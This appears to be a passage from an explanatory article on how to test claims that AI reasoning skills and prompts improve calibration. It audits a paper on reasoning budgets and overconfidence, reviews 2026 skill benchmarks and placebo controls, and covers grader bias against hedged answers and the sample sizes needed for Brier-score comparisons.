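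The second skill's instructions, reproduced on Playbooks' *bayesian-reasoning-calibration skill* page, contain a more direct promise to help users "make better forecasts, avoid overconfidence". The model performs a Bayesian update, then grades its own work using a rubric with a minimum acceptable score of 3.5. The rubric covers whether the prior uses base rates, whether the arithmetic is right and whether the final probability is calibrated.

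A model can check the arithmetic of a single forecast but not its calibration. In the skill's example, a company estimates a 60 per cent chance that more than a fifth of its customers will adopt a new feature. In a trial, 35 per cent of users adopt it. The example assumes that such a result has a 75 per cent chance if the hypothesis is true and a 15 per cent chance if it is false, which raises the estimate to 88 per cent. If the 15 per cent chance were instead 40 per cent, the same correct arithmetic would give 74 per cent.

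The skill's page includes instructions for users to track their forecasts and compare them with outcomes. This is the right test, but the page has no results from one. The nearest evidence comes from Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments, in which a Bayesian prompt much shorter than this skill made 2024 models' forecasts worse. Those results may not apply to this skill or to current models.

Quality marks in skill directories don't verify claimed gains. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *bayesian-reasoning-calibration* (2026) audit passed the skill, but it assessed security and found only written instructions and a data file. In Sha, Zhao and colleagues' *SkillCenter* (2026), a library of 216,938 skills, GPT-5.2 scored about half of them for quality, averaging 3.91 out of 5. These scores, like the Bayesian skill's rubric, record a model's rating of a text, and Sha and colleagues describe them as an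 internal signal, not external validation.

### Auditing a paper on reasoning budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath published enough numbers for a reader to check their claim, which is that larger reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". They wrote 47 trick questions. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it gains three metres each day and slips back two each night. (The answer is eight, because on the eighth day it reaches the top before it can slip.)

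The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each question three times under each of four instructions. These ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. After each answer, the model was asked for its confidence between 0 and 1. The study also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning.

The overconfidence gap in this table is mean confidence minus accuracy, so adding the gap to accuracy recovers the mean confidence.

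| Model and reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| 8B, light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| 8B, medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| 8B, heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |
| 70B, none | 0.825 | 0.155 | 0.980 | 0.035 |

#### Checking the claim against the table

Hiremath and Hiremath predict that calibration error first falls as a model reasons more and then rises. Their reported expected calibration error instead rises from 0.044 to 0.104 and then falls to 0.015. They acknowledge that the results don't match the predicted curve, but still call them partly consistent with it because the error doesn't move steadily in one direction.

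The overconfidence gap doesn't fit the claim either, since it was largest when the model didn't reason at all. Hiremath and Hiremath also say the gap stayed above 0.25 at every budget, but two of the four values are slightly below that, though this makes no practical difference.

#### Checking the columns against each other

A more serious problem is that the ECE and the overconfidence gap can't both be right. If w is the share of answers in a confidence bin, then

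ECE = sum of w × |confidence − accuracy| ≥ |mean confidence − overall accuracy|.

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin. If it is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the errors partly cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE, so the ECE is larger. The ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of the overall gap. Hiremath and Hiremath give this standard definition, with ten bins, yet in all five rows their ECE is smaller than the gap. Without reasoning, the 8B model's ECE should have been at least 0.493, more than 11 times the reported figure.

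The small number of questions can't explain this, because chance tends to inflate ECE. Averaging over three runs can't either, because the reported variation between runs is much too small.

The ECE column is probably the wrong one. Elsewhere in the paper, Hiremath and Hiremath give the model's confidence under heavy reasoning as about 0.984, which agrees with the accuracy and gap columns. A speculative explanation is a bug that leaves answers with a confidence of exactly 1 out of the top bin. All 11 confident errors the paper lists have that confidence, so such a bug would remove many of the worst errors from the calculation.

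#### What the remaining numbers support

If the accuracy and gap columns are right, reasoning roughly halved the model's overconfidence. Accuracy rose from 46 per cent without reasoning to 74 per cent with heavy reasoning, while mean confidence rose only from 95 to 98 per cent. The model behaved much like responder A from the scoring examples, who says 95 per cent every time, and its calibration improved mainly because more of its answers were right. But its confidence had little room to rise from 95 per cent, so this was a poor test of whether reasoning inflates confidence.

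The gap widened from 0.249 with light reasoning to 0.336 with medium reasoning. Nearly all of the increase came from an 8-point drop in accuracy. The rows average about 115 usable answers each, drawn from only 47 questions, so chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Only 574 of the 705 possible answers in the five rows were usable. The researchers discarded replies in which the model declined to answer or expressed its confidence in words, such as "moderately confident". They note that this may have removed the answers the model was least sure of and made it look more overconfident than it was.

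The budgets were also set by instructions rather than by limits on length. The heavy instruction was to try several approaches and check the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of its content.

The error in the ECE column matters because the paper bases practical advice on it. For tasks such as counting and combinatorics, Hiremath and Hiremath recommend either no reasoning or heavy reasoning over a brief chain of thought. But a brief chain of thought did far better than no reasoning, and about as well as heavy reasoning, on the overconfidence gap across all the questions. They also propose stopping a model once its confidence exceeds an estimate of its accuracy, but they didn't test this rule.

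Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the small sample, the lost responses and the missing results for the larger model, and they call their evidence preliminary. It is still reasonable to conclude, more narrowly, that one small model was very overconfident on trick questions under every instruction, and less so when it reasoned. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unknown whether reasoning made the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

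### Skills tested with and without

Several studies from 2026 run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a skill. They measure whether the agent completes the task, not how confident it is, so they can't show that a skill improves calibration. They do show how much the apparent benefit depends on how the test is designed.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-selected skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent and all 18 combinations improved, although pass rates fell on 13 tasks. On the three combinations where models wrote their own skills first, the pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A reasoning method that a model drafts for itself therefore needs testing as much as any other.

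The design favoured the expert-selected skills in two ways. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, which probably raised the average gain. People also chose the right skills for each task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillBuffBench* that this gives an upper bound, because an agent in ordinary use has to find the right skill in a library of mostly irrelevant ones. Their benchmark, which has no results yet, will test agents in that situation. Some of its checks test whether an agent declines to draw a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient, which is closer to what a calibration skill is meant to do.

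*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no average benefit from 98 public programming skills. Han and colleagues had a model write ten tasks to suit each skill, and ran four combinations of model and agent software. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6 to 76.9 per cent. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Han and colleagues note that the lack of a significant effect doesn't mean the effect is zero, since ten tasks can reveal only a fairly consistent difference.

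The six significant results are weak evidence too, since about five of 98 useless skills would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) reanalysed released results from this benchmark in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* and found that no apparent gain remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. A few of the effects may still be real. The most helpful skill led agents to use a software library that the tasks expected, and it helped on nine of its ten tasks.

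#### Placebos

An agent might do better with a skill just because it has more relevant-sounding text to read, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. Chettupalli and Dingari did so in one set of experiments by writing a placebo for each published skill, similar in length but without the rules they were testing.

One of the skills taught Associated Press news style, and its placebo gave general advice on writing and checking news. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 of the same 44 without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice reminded the model of conventions it already knew. With the real skill, the model passed 11 of 13 tasks, compared with 1 without it. For a calibration method, a comparable placebo would be general advice on careful thinking that doesn't mention base rates or rival hypotheses.

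A skill can also work for reasons unrelated to its content. Chettupalli and Dingari deliberately wrote a mathematics skill containing wrong shortcuts, and the pass rate of the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL rose by 5.7 points, though this gain was too small to be conclusive even after 600 problems. The shortcuts probably helped by keeping the model from reaching its length limit, which it did in 35 per cent of answers without the skill and 1 per cent with it. Three mathematics skills published by other people lowered the pass rates of both models tested.

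#### Testing until something passes

Developers often revise a prompt, test it again and stop when the score improves. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated what this does to error rates. When they repeated an ordinary significance test after every new task, useless skills passed 20 to 35 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A test designed for repeated checking solved that problem, but a useless skill still had a 42 per cent chance of passing if its author could submit it 20 times.

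Someone auditing a claimed gain should ask how many versions the developer tried and whether the final version was tested on new questions. A skill also tends to look better than it is if the developer stops testing it as soon as it passes. In one simulation, where a skill's true benefit was 5 points, the average estimate at the moment of approval was 67 per cent too high.

### Graders that mark hedged answers down

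A test can have sound statistics and still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability being tested and measuring its components separately. For calibrated conclusions, that means scoring calibration and discrimination separately.

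The risk is greatest when another language model grades the answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a 2024 benchmark paper, tested model graders on answers with added expressions of certainty or doubt that didn't affect correctness. Most of the model graders were biased by these phrases, especially against hedges, whereas human graders judged the answers by their correctness.

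*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same preference for confident answers when models graded job interviews. Hedged answers scored 2.610 on average and confident ones 3.276. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the difference on average, but some models remained biased or became more so.

A grader of this kind could score a method lower for expressing doubt about exactly the claims that deserve it. A developer who then revised the method to raise its score would remove those hedges.

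Other biases could favour a structured method. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists the preference for confident answers as a bias to test for, along with preferences for longer answers, citations and specific details such as numbers. A structured analysis with base rates and lists of evidence is likely to be longer than a plain answer and to contain more citations and specific details, so it could win a comparison even if its conclusions were no better.

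*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that grading criteria that reward appropriate hedging can partly offset the bias. But a grader that cannot identify which claims are doubtful may reward a model for hedging everything. Comparing stated confidence with known answers avoids this problem, because the grader only has to judge whether each claim is true. People make mistakes at that step too, such as the mislabelled requests for clarification in Sadi and colleagues' study.

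### How many questions a comparison needs

Bean and colleagues also found that only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without either, a reader can't tell whether a small improvement is due to chance.

Suppose a developer wants to detect an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score. Both prompts answer the same questions, and the developer subtracts one score from the other on each question. The number of questions needed is approximately

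n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ difference to detect)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the second bracket is 10² = 100 and n is about 785.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.10 is plausible. For example, suppose a baseline prompt gives forecasts of 70 per cent, and the new method 80 per cent, for events that each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. When an event happens, the new method's Brier score is better by 0.05 (0.04 instead of 0.09). When it doesn't, the score is worse by 0.15 (0.64 instead of 0.49). On average the new method is worse by 0.01, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 660 questions to detect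 that every one of the new method's forecasts was 10 points too high.

If each prompt in this example had its own set of questions, the developer would need far more questions, about 8,600 per set, because luck in which events happened would affect each score separately.

With the standard deviation held at 0.10, these are the smallest improvements that tests of various sizes could reliably detect:

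| Questions | Smallest detectable difference in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 47 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.028 |
| 785 | 0.010 |
| 3,140 | 0.005 |

The number of questions needed falls quickly if the differences vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.056, roughly that of Schoenegger and colleagues' differences after averaging over four models, about 250 questions would be enough instead of 785. A developer can estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot and use it to choose the number of questions before the main test.

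Repeated runs can't replace additional questions. Asking each of 47 questions three times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but the results still depend on whether those 47 questions happen to suit the method.
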